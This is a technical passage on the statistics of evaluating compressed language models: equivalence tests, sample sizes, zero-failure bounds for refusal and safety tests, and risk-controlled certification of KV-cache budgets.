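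The results also depend on how the benchmarks are combined. Pooling all questions works best when the loss is spread evenly, but it can hide a loss on one small benchmark. With 8-bit weights, for example, Llama lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on GPQA, a set of 1,192 difficult science questions. The pooled test did not detect a significant loss (p = 0.21), while a test based on the benchmark with the strongest sign of loss gave p = 0.014. Kübler and colleagues use both tests, along with Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks.

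### Equivalence within a margin

A test that finds no evidence of harm may simply be too small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe reading such a result as "no difference" as one of the most common errors in the scientific literature. Showing that a difference is negligible requires an equivalence test. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST:

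1. Choose a margin m, the largest change that would not matter in practice.
2. Assume that the true loss is at least m, and check whether the data contradict this at the 5% level.
3. Assume that the true gain is at least m, and check that too.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if the data contradict both assumptions.

This gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. With churn c, net change d and n requests, the standard error is √((c − d²)/n), and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of d. The next table applies this check to two invented tests with a margin m of 2 points.

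| | 1,000 requests | 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Broken / repaired | 60 / 55 | 240 / 220 |
| Net change (points) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% interval (points) | −2.3 to +1.3 | −1.4 to +0.4 |
| Equivalent within 2 points? | Not shown | Yes |

McNemar's test finds no significant harm in either case, but only the larger test rules out a loss of 2 points.

Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can choose one that the model happens to meet. In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, Lakens (2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest. No formula gives that number, and Tomek and colleagues say it depends on the field and on the consequences of acting on the result. Drug regulators, for example, treat two formulations as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

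A compressed model can be measurably worse and still count as equivalent if the loss is within the chosen margin. For Llama with quantized cache and attention, the 90% interval for the loss is about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Although the loss is almost certainly real, the model would pass with a margin of 2 points but not 1.

An equivalence test also measures only the average change. In the invented case where compression breaks 300 of 10,000 requests and repairs another 300, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 points below zero to 0.4 points above. An operator could certify equivalence within half a point even though 3% of requests newly fail. Testing more requests would narrow the interval but would not lower that failure rate.

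### How many requests an equivalence test needs

Singh calculates the number of requests from the churn c and the margin m:

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})\sqrt{c}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here z₀.₉₅ = 1.645 sets the 5% error rate of each one-sided test, and z₀.₈₀ = 0.842 sets the power at 80%. At the median churn in Singh's survey, 12%, a margin of 2 points requires

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.12}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}855.$$

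But the 80% applies to each of the two tests separately, and a model has to pass both to count as equivalent. If the true difference is zero, the model fails each test 20% of the time and never fails both at once, so it passes both only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% means using 1.282 instead of 0.842 in the calculation, which increases the requirement to about 2,570 requests.

By Singh's formula, a margin of 3 points needs 825 requests and a margin of 1 point needs 7,420, because halving the margin quadruples the number of requests needed. A small real loss also raises that number. If compression causes a real loss of 1 point, a test with a 2-point margin has only 1 point of room left and needs about 7,420 requests.

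A harder benchmark can need fewer questions. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on the harder GPQA, where compression changed fewer answers. An operator can measure churn in a small pilot and use it to plan the full test.

Many existing evaluations are too small to show whether a model changed meaningfully. Of the leaderboard comparisons Singh surveyed, 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Among one vendor's newer models, the share was 78%. These models changed less, but most tests still could not show whether the change was negligible.

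### What published equivalence claims report

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, or nearly so. The claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and serving software documentation. One was ineligible because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source, which left 16.

None of the 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only a measured result. None released the individual outputs for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders could not repeat the paired comparison. Three released outputs for other tasks.

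Sample size was a smaller problem. Five claims gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten used at least as many questions as the formula requires for a 2-point margin. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when it needed 2,010. That result depends on the assumed churn, which Singh estimated from similar models in the survey because none of the sources had reported it. The ten passes are also less reassuring because the formula has low power.

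The audit doesn't show that any claim is false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field. It does show that readers could not check these claims against a standard the claimants had set themselves. Singh proposes five requirements for future claims:

1. State the margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of questions with the number required.
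5. Release the result for every question.

The last requirement is easy to meet, since the results for a few thousand questions fit in a file of a few megabytes. It is also the most useful for finding tail failures, because others can then see which answers went wrong. The standard does not require a limit on severe failures, so an operator has to add one.

### What zero failures show

Suppose severe failures occur with probability p, independently on each request. The chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

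$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in this rule is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

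For language models, 300 clean tests support a limit of about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model that does fail would nevertheless produce a clean result:

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
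| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on one request in a thousand would complete all 520 AdvBench requests without a failure more often than not. None of the eight safety test sets that Kaur examined has more than 2,100 items, so none is large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

For refusal flips, n is the number of requests the model refused at full memory. Mistral-7B refused 328 AdvBench requests, so even if it still refused all of them after compression, the upper limit on its flip rate would be 0.9%, compared with 0.57% for 520 requests. Mistral-Small-24B lost no AdvBench refusals with a 4-bit cache in the study by Xu and colleagues, but that result can't rule out a flip rate of 0.5%.

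The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so an operator who wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 4,700 tests if one of them fails. The operator should choose the number of tests in advance, because adding more after each failure until the limit looks acceptable raises the chance of a wrong approval above 5%.

The calculation also assumes independent tests. Many test sets contain groups of prompts with nearly the same wording, and a model that passes one will probably pass the rest. For groups of average size m and a correlation ρ between results within a group, Kaur gives the approximate effective sample size as

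$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure. Running the same prompt ten times helps estimate how often that prompt fails but adds little information about other prompts, so it doesn't count as ten independent tests either.

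### Rare request types need their own sample

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group of requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks the model to make a payment. A random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about ten of these. If nothing fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% for all requests, but 26% for payment requests because the sample has only about ten of them. The two limits are consistent because payment requests are so rare that a 26% failure rate among them would add only about 0.03% to the overall rate.

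The operator needs about 300 payment requests to show that fewer than 1% of payments fail. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 300,000 requests, so collecting payment requests separately is far more efficient.

The more request types an operator sets limits for, the more likely it is that at least one limit is wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes the same issue in engineering and medicine, where people monitor many possible failures, most of them not yet seen. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the types. With ten types and a separate sample for each, every limit gets a 0.5% chance of error. The rule changes from 3/n to about 5.3/n, so each type needs about 5,300 clean tests instead of 2,995 to support a limit of 0.1%.

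### Many budgets, many false alarms

A sweep with five compression methods at four budgets involves 20 comparisons. If none of the settings does any harm and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, one false alarm is expected on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here from 5% to 0.25%. It works even when the tests are related, as they are when every setting uses the same prompts, but it makes each test less sensitive. With no repairs, five breaks were enough for significance in a single McNemar test, but the stricter threshold requires nine.

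This matters for one small loss that Kübler and colleagues highlight as significant. An 8-bit cache lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B by 0.29 points, with a pooled p-value of 2.5%. But this was one of 13 compressed models in their main comparison, and correcting for just the four versions of the 70B model would raise the p-value to 10%. The result for the 8B model with quantized cache and attention is much stronger. It easily remains significant after correcting for all 13 models and all three ways of combining benchmarks, while the GPQA finding does not.

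Testing many settings can also make an unsafe one look safe. Suppose 20 settings each have a severe failure rate of 1%, and the operator tests each on its own 299 requests. Each setting has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is again about 64%. If the operator reports only that setting's result, the 1% limit is misleading. A simple safeguard is to choose the setting on one set of requests and test it on a fresh set. Choosing a memory budget with a formal guarantee requires a procedure that accounts for the search.

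### Targeted and representative test sets

The earlier experiments suggest testing requests to copy long identifiers, prompts with several instructions, dangerous requests, and tool calls with exact amounts. A few hundred of these tests can reveal a fault that would show up in ordinary traffic only after many thousands of requests. One confirmed leak or wrong payment may be enough to reject a compression setting.

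However, the share of targeted tests that fail is not the failure rate in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. Even if every targeted test passes, the model may still fail on requests that the test set doesn't contain. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a result with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

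Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, although they may still resemble deliberate attacks, for which no comparable public collection exists.

An operator who knows how common each type of request is can correct for the extra targeted tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws more tests from inputs that are likely to fail and then gives each a smaller weight. If P(x) is the probability of request x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

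$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 2% of real requests involve copying a long identifier, but the operator makes them half of a 1,000-request test. Ten of the 500 copying requests fail, and none of the others do. The failure rate in the test is 1%. Each failure has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimated rate in use is 10 × 0.04/1,000, or 0.04%.

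That estimate is uncertain because zero failures among the 500 other requests still allow a failure rate of 0.6% in that group, which makes up 98% of real use. The operator has learned a good deal about copying but can't rule out an overall failure rate near 0.6%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* mixes ordinary requests into the targeted sample to reduce the chance of missing such failures, which also keeps the weights from becoming extremely large. The correction requires knowing how common each type of request is, which may be unknown for new kinds of attack.

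A targeted test set that finds no failures is stronger evidence if the operator can show that it detects them when they exist. Kaur recommends testing the set on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. For example, if a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence. The whole campaign counts as one test, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the earlier replies.

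An operator can check the targeted test set by running it on a model compressed at a setting known to break refusals or tool calls. If the set doesn't detect those failures, a clean result at a milder setting is little evidence that the model is free of them. Even if it does, the operator still needs to try it on a mildly damaged model, because a collapsed model is much easier to catch than one that occasionally gets a digit wrong.

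## Can a memory budget be certified against bad failures?

Operators usually pick a memory budget first and then measure how much quality drops. With risk control, they first decide how large a loss is tolerable on one request and how often larger losses may occur, then look for the smallest budget that meets both limits.

### Tolerance, risk limit and confidence

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, apply this idea to eviction. As before, D is the loss on one request relative to the full-memory reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator fixes three numbers in advance:

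- The tolerance τ is the largest loss that the operator will overlook. Kang and colleagues use 0.10, or ten points out of 100. Any larger loss is a material degradation.
- The risk limit ε is the largest acceptable share of requests with a material degradation, here 5%.
- The confidence level 1 − δ is the minimum chance that the procedure returns a budget within the risk limit, here 95%.

If b is the budget that the procedure selects, the guarantee is

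$$\Pr\bigl[\,P(D_b>\tau)\le\varepsilon\,\bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is taken over requests, so the formula gives no guarantee for any particular request. The outer probability is taken over the calibration data, the sample of requests used to select the budget. An unlucky sample can make a bad budget look good, and δ limits how often that happens.

### A test at each budget

The procedure needs paired data, meaning that each calibration request runs once with the full cache and once at every budget under test. It has five steps:

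1. Before seeing any results, list the budgets from largest to smallest. Kang and colleagues use 80%, 75% and so on down to 20%.
2. At the first budget, count the material degradations, K, among the n calibration requests.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing K or fewer if the true rate were exactly ε.
4. If that chance is at most δ, certify the budget and move on to the next smaller one. Otherwise, stop.
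5. Use the last certified budget, or full memory if even the first one failed.

Step 3 is a binomial calculation:

$$p=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{n}{k}\varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$$

With 1,200 requests, a true rate of 5% produces 60 degradations on average. The chance of 47 or fewer is about 4.5%, and the chance of 48 or fewer is about 6%. A budget therefore passes only with 47 or fewer degradations, an observed rate of at most 3.9%.

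This is a version of the general method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. Testing 13 budgets would normally require a correction for multiple comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off from 47 to about 40. The fixed order makes the correction unnecessary because the procedure can't certify any unsafe budget without first passing the earliest unsafe one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

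The drawback is that the procedure never tests the budgets after the first failure, even if one of them would have passed. The order also has to be chosen without using the calibration data. An operator who tries all 13 budgets on that data and then picks an order based on the results loses the guarantee.

### Which budgets passed

Kang and colleagues used 12 LongBench tasks, with 100 calibration requests and 100 held-out requests from each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure stopped at these points:

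| Method | Last certified budget | Degradations | Next budget | Degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 75% | 42 | 70% | 50 |
| AdaKV | 65% | 40 | 60% | 49 |
| DefensiveKV | 40% | 44 | 35% | 58 |
| Layer-DefensiveKV | 35% | 43 | 30% | 48 |

Layer-DefensiveKV is the version of DefensiveKV that also divides the budget between layers. All four rejected budgets had observed rates between 4.0% and 4.8%, so an operator who only checked for a rate below 5% would have accepted them and kept 5 to 10 percentage points less of the cache. On the held-out requests, Layer-DefensiveKV had 64 degradations (5.3%) at 30% and 48 (4.0%) at 35%. The difference is consistent with the case for caution, but one sample isn't enough to establish that the true rate at 30% is above the limit.

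A cautious test also rejects some acceptable budgets. With 1,200 requests, a budget whose true failure rate is 4% passes only about half the time, while one with a true rate of 3% nearly always passes. Using 12,000 requests would reduce these rejections, because the cut-off would rise to an observed rate of about 4.7%.

The researchers repeated the procedure with Mistral-7B, and with Llama on RULER prompts of about 32,000 tokens. Each cell shows the budget the procedure returned and then the degradation rate on held-out requests.

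| Method | Llama, LongBench | Mistral, LongBench | Llama, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 75% (2.5%) | 70% (3.3%) | full memory |
| AdaKV | 65% (3.1%) | 70% (2.6%) | 70% (2.8%) |
| DefensiveKV | 40% (4.1%) | 40% (5.1%) | 45% (3.0%) |
| Layer-DefensiveKV | 35% (4.0%) | 45% (3.9%) | 35% (3.5%) |

A memory budget certified on one kind of request may not be safe for another. SnapKV passed at a 75% budget on LongBench but failed at 80% on RULER, with 135 degradations in 1,300 requests. Kang and colleagues tested no budget between 80% and 100%, so the procedure fell back to full memory, though a 90% budget might have passed.

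The 5.1% for DefensiveKV on Mistral is 61 degradations, one more than 5% of 1,200. That doesn't refute the certificate, since a budget with a true rate of 4.5% would produce 61 or more degradations in about 18% of samples of that size.

Each certificate also covers only one combination of model, method and benchmark. An operator who runs the procedure on all four methods and deploys the one with the smallest budget has four chances of getting a wrong certificate. Dividing δ by four would restore the guarantee and lower the cut-off from 47 to 43. Using fresh calibration data for the chosen method would also restore it.

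The memory budget depends heavily on the tolerance. When Kang and colleagues recalculated the Llama results on LongBench with a tolerance of five points instead of ten, the budget for Layer-DefensiveKV rose from 35% to 65%, and the budget for SnapKV rose from 75% to full memory. With a ten-point tolerance and a risk limit of 20%, all four methods reached the smallest budget on the list. These recalculations are exploratory. An operator who picks a tolerance after seeing which one saves the most memory has to calibrate again.

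### How a certificate can hide a weak task

The 5% limit applies to the average degradation rate across all the tasks. On RULER, Layer-DefensiveKV at 35% degraded 46 of the 1,300 held-out requests. Of these, 29 were among the 100 requests for common-word extraction, in which the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list. DefensiveKV degraded 15% of the common-word requests and AdaKV 9%. This task is probably hard for any method that deletes part of the prompt, because the repeated words are spread throughout it.

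Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give the general limit. If a group makes up a share s of the total and the overall rate is at most ε, the rate within the group can be as high as

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

Each RULER task is one thirteenth of the total, so a 5% certificate allows a single task to fail 65% of the time. A group that makes up less than 5% of requests has no protection, because every request in it could fail without exceeding the limit.

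A method that adapts its budget to each request can match the full cache on average and still score lower on one data set. ReFreeKV (Ni, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the first four tokens highest and then works backwards from the newest. It keeps tokens in that order until dropping the rest would change the overall size of the attention weights by less than 1%, a threshold it uses for every kind of input. With Llama 3 8B, it kept 63.7% of the cache on average over 13 data sets and scored 0.12% above the full cache. But its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 70.3 to 64.2.

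Kang and colleagues chose the threshold as the setting to certify. The strictest value on their list, 0.05%, passed with 39 degradations in 1,200 requests, and the next, 0.1%, failed with 53. The procedure stopped there, before reaching the usual 1%. At 0.05%, ReFreeKV kept 87% of the cache on average and degraded 3.5% of the held-out requests. The mean score fell only from 32.1 to 32.0, yet 20% of the TriviaQA requests lost more than ten points. The TriviaQA mean fell from 82.1 to 71.9, but gains on other tasks, such as a rise from 12.0 to 19.1 in question classification, offset the drop.

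ReFreeKV did the most damage on TriviaQA, the task where it kept the least of the cache. This is possibly because its measure squares the attention weights, so many small weights count for very little. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.7, and a passage of 100 tokens has weights of 0.001 each. The passage gets 10% of the attention, but removing it changes the measure by only about 0.01%, well under even the strictest threshold.

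Noise from small samples alone does not explain these weak tasks. Kang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for 147 combinations of task and setting, correcting for the number of comparisons. The intervals for common-word extraction with Layer-DefensiveKV (14.6% to 47.1%) and TriviaQA with ReFreeKV (8.2% to 37.1%) both lie entirely above 5%.

Checking each task's mean would have revealed the TriviaQA problem, but a task's mean can still hide severe failures. On LCC, a code-completion task, Layer-DefensiveKV at 35% raised the mean score from 71.0 to 75.2, but 3% of requests lost more than ten points.

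An operator could instead require every task to pass its own test before accepting a budget. This needs more data but no correction for the number of tasks, since a budget that is unsafe for one task would be accepted only if that task passed its own test. With 100 requests per task and a 5% limit, a task could have at most one degradation and still pass. Each of the four certified Llama budgets on LongBench had at least one task with six or more degradations in its 100 held-out requests.

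### TRACE and the limit on expected loss

TRACE, which keeps only the tool schemas that a smaller model selects for each turn, has a different kind of guarantee. Luo and colleagues choose k, the largest number of schemas TRACE may keep, to limit the expected loss on a new task. They do this with conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

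Turns in the same conversation affect one another, so Luo and colleagues calculate one loss for each complete task. For a task with T turns, let b_i be 1 if the model succeeds on turn i with its full cache and 0 if it fails, and let c_i(k) be the same with at most k schemas. The net loss is

$$N(k)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(b_i-c_i(k)\bigr)\right).$$

The method requires a loss that never rises as k grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the true risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss, whatever limit is set. A model occasionally does worse with more tools, so Luo and colleagues replace the loss at each k with the worst loss at that k or any larger one. If a task's loss is 0.5 with three schemas, 0 with five, 0.25 with eight and 0 with all of them, the adjusted losses are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

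Let R(k) be the mean adjusted loss over n calibration tasks, and α the limit on expected loss. The rule selects the smallest k for which

$$\frac{n\,R(k)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The added 1 treats the next task as a total failure. With 140 tasks and a limit of 10%, the mean adjusted loss can be at most 9.4%. The proof assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that the new task is as likely as any calibration task to occupy any place in the sequence.

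| Model and prompts | Most schemas kept | Prompt cache retained | Mean net loss on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 3 | 16.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, long | 3 | 24.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 5 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, long | 8 | 25.8% | 6.6% |

The first two columns come from calibration on all the tasks. The held-out losses come from 400 repetitions, each calibrated on 80% of the tasks and tested on the rest. Depending on the model and prompts, the rule fell back to keeping every schema in 9% to 47% of these repetitions. Keeping every schema has zero loss by definition, so if the reported averages include the fallbacks, the average loss when TRACE did compress was higher than reported. With a limit of 5%, all four combinations of model and prompts fell back to keeping every schema.

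The strong compression at 10% also depends on the choice of loss. Under the net loss, a repaired turn cancels a broken one in the same task. If a model used to succeed on turns 1 and 2 of a four-turn task and now succeeds on turns 2 and 3, the net loss is zero, although the user has lost turn 1. Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter loss, the share of previously successful turns that break. Under that loss and the same 10% limit, the smaller model's ranking of the tools allowed no compression for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple keyword ranking required keeping 16 schemas, which made the prompt's cache only about 1.5 times smaller.

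They attribute part of this to the decoding variations mentioned earlier, which cause some previously successful turns to fail even when the prompt contains exactly the schemas in the reference calls. That is a fair reason to report the net loss as well. But a user whose payment fails is not helped when the model gets a later turn right by chance, so the stricter loss is more appropriate for actions with lasting effects.

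### Expected loss and the frequency of large losses

An expected loss of 10% could mean that every task loses a tenth of its turns, or that one task in ten loses all of them. Both satisfy TRACE's limit, which restricts large losses only indirectly and weakly. Dividing the mean loss by the tolerance, as before, shows that at most 20% of tasks can lose half their turns or more.

Conformal risk control can also limit how often the loss exceeds the tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that replacing the loss with 1 when it exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise is enough, because the expected value of this new loss is the frequency of large losses. TRACE could use this version, but it would need a new calibration.

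Even then, the guarantee would be weaker than the one for eviction. With 1,200 requests and a 5% limit, the conformal rule accepts up to 59 degradations, while the binomial test accepts 47. The conformal rule keeps the degradation rate within 5% only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so samples that lead to a rate of 7% can be offset by samples that lead to 3%. The binomial test limits the chance of exceeding 5% to one in twenty. The four Llama budgets that failed the binomial test had 48 to 58 degradations, so all four would have met the conformal cut-off, at least before the adjustment for losses that rise as the budget grows.

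The binomial guarantee is usually more useful because an operator calibrates once and then keeps using the result. But the conformal rule makes better use of small samples, which matters when each calibration task is a long conversation.

### Changed traffic and changed settings

Both guarantees apply to new requests that resemble the calibration data. Even a change in how common each type of request is can break them. For Layer-DefensiveKV on RULER, the observed rates were 29% on common-word extraction and 1.4% on the other twelve tasks together. If common-word extraction grew from a thirteenth of the traffic to a fifth, the overall rate would be

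$$0.2\times 29\%+0.8\times 1.4\%\approx 6.9\%.$$

At half the traffic, it would be about 15%.

More generally, when the mix of requests changes, the failure rate at a fixed budget can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. If that distance is 2%, a 5% limit becomes at most 7%. An operator who knows how the mix has changed can reweight the calibration requests to match. Neither the bound nor the reweighting helps much with a new kind of request whose frequency nobody has measured.

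Larger changes can do far more damage. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that limits errors in the part of a model's reasoning it accepts. The paper reports that, with a 5% target, the actual error rate was 14.8% when the method was calibrated on arithmetic and used on GSM8K. When it was calibrated on GSM8K and used on arithmetic, the rate was 5.1%, close to the target but without a guarantee.

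In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated a rule that withholds uncertain answers so that the error rate among the rest stays below 10%. The error rate exceeded that limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another data set. The test was severe because the models got 40% to 84% of the new questions wrong before any answers were withheld. Even at 40%, any rule must withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the limit.

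A certificate can also stop holding when the operator changes the serving settings, even if the requests stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested sets of candidate answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. The eight models ran with 4-bit weights and a fixed temperature, which controls how sharply a model favours its top choices. Sets calibrated under the same settings included the right answer 90.2% of the time. Sets calibrated under other temperatures or weight precisions included it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% at worst. Low temperatures caused the largest failures, and heavy quantization made them worse.

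Their experiment didn't involve a compressed cache, and a temperature change would not affect greedy decoding. But the experiment shows why a certificate has to specify the whole configuration. Changing the model also matters. Luo and colleagues recalibrated TRACE with Llama-3.1-8B for the first turns of tasks, using the stricter loss. The rule then kept every schema at a 10% limit and allowed compression to eight schemas only at a 20% limit.

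### Requests that depend on one another

The binomial test assumes that calibration requests are independent. If the 1,200 requests came in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size would be about 632. The cut-off for the observed rate would then fall from 3.9% to about 3.5%. Rahman and colleagues point out the same problem with tool calls, where counting several fields from one conversation can make a sample look larger than it is.

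Luo and colleagues solve this for calibration by using whole tasks as the unit. But they claim no guarantee for runs in which the model continues from its own calls, because their calibration started every turn from a correct history.

### When the reference is poor or the harm is unequal

If the model already scores zero on a request with its full cache, compression can't lower the score, so the request counts as a success for compression. In the LongBench tests with Llama, this was true of 253 of the 1,200 held-out requests. Layer-DefensiveKV degraded 48 requests, which is 4.0% of the total but 5.1% of the 947 whose scores could fall. Adding more zero-score requests to the calibration set would lower the measured risk without making compression any safer.

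TRACE's net loss has the same weakness because it divides by all the turns in a task. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on about half of the standard turns, so a loss of 10% of all turns can amount to roughly 20% of the successful ones. The stricter loss divides only by the turns the model got right. For eviction, an operator can do the same by calibrating only on requests with an acceptable full-memory answer. Falling back to full memory means only that compression adds no harm.

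Both methods also count failures regardless of severity. A summary that drops eleven points and a payment to the wrong account each count as one material degradation. Serious failures need their own limit and sample, just as rare request types do. Rahman and colleagues set separate limits for different kinds of tool arguments, such as payment accounts and credentials. Under the conformal rule, n examples can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), even if none of them fail. Their calibration sets held at most 22 credentials, too few for any limit below 4.3%, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk arguments.

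### What a 5% limit allows

A service with a million requests a day could have 50,000 material degradations and stay within a 5% limit. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 requests to complete a task would have a 92% chance of at least one material degradation, if failures were independent.

The same procedure works with a limit of 0.1%, but 1,200 requests are too few to certify any budget at that limit. Even with no failures, certification would take the 2,995 requests calculated earlier. The lowest held-out rate among the compressed budgets that Kang and colleagues certified was 2.5%, far above the 0.1% limit.

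## Can a system notice a bad approximation while it is generating?

A certificate that limits material degradations to 5% of requests doesn't show whether the current request is one of them. Requests differ widely in how much of the cache they need, so a budget that suits most traffic can be far too small for a particular request. Ni and colleagues found that with Llama 3 8B and half the cache retained, SnapKV preserved the full-memory score on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, but only 17% of the full-memory score on GSM8K.

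A system that estimates the damage for each request can respond by keeping more of the cache, fetching missing entries, or returning to the full cache. Once generation has started, the last two are possible only if a complete copy of the cache still exists. That copy is usually in the computer's main memory (host memory), which is larger than the graphics processor's (GPU's) own memory but much slower for the GPU to read.

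### Keeping more of the cache for difficult prompts

ReFreeKV, the method by Ni and colleagues, sets a budget for each prompt just before generation starts. Let a₁ to aₙ be the attention weights that the last prompt token gives to all positions, in the order of priority described earlier. In each layer, ReFreeKV keeps the smallest number of tokens i for which

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^2}}<0.01.$$

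Suppose five tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. Keeping two leaves a difference of 1.8%, and keeping three leaves 0.6%, so ReFreeKV keeps three. ReFreeKV always keeps the full cache for the first two layers.

On Llama 3 8B, the share retained ranged from 15% on a set of meeting summaries to 93% on GSM8K, so the method gives more memory to a task that needs it. But it uses only the attention from the last prompt token, which may miss text that becomes important later, such as the middle digits of an invoice number. The TriviaQA failures described earlier also show that an answer can fail while the measure barely changes.

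*CompilerKV* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two warning signs from the last 64 positions of the prompt: the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens, and the perplexity of the text. It looks up both values in a table compiled beforehand from about 50,000 prompts to get a threshold for each layer. Tokens that score above the threshold stay in the cache. Riskier prompts get a lower threshold, so more of their tokens are kept.

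Removing CompilerKV's risk adjustment lowered the LongBench average by 3.4 to 5.4 points on four models. But CompilerKV has a fixed maximum, which was 512 tokens in the main tests. Under that limit, a prompt that needs 2,000 tokens still gets 512, and the deleted entries can't be recovered.

Yang and colleagues also report a tail score, the tenth percentile of the task averages. CompilerKV had the best tail score among the compressed methods at every budget they tested. The comparison uses 16 LongBench tasks, so the tenth percentile lies near the second-lowest task average. The score therefore measures performance on the weakest tasks rather than individual failed requests. If 10 of a task's 200 requests go from perfect to useless, its average falls by five points, but the tail score doesn't change unless that task is already among the weakest. The score also depends on which tasks are hard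 without compression. With its full cache, Llama 3 8B averaged only 5.2 on its weakest task and 21.8 on the next.

### PAGE and the choice not to evict

For some prompts, the best choice may be to evict nothing. *PAGE* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) calls a prompt capacity-bound if eviction lowers accuracy at every budget tested. It calls a prompt dilution-prone if eviction improves accuracy at some budget, because eviction removes similar-looking text that draws attention away from the answer.

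PAGE tries to tell these apart by measuring how much the attention heads agree:

1. For each head, find the 32 tokens that get the most attention from the end of the prompt.
2. For each pair of heads in a layer, divide the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 16 tokens give 16/48, or 0.33.
3. Average this over the pairs, then subtract the average for the last third of the layers from the average for the first third.
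4. If the drop is at least 0.07, run an ordinary eviction method. Otherwise, keep the full cache.

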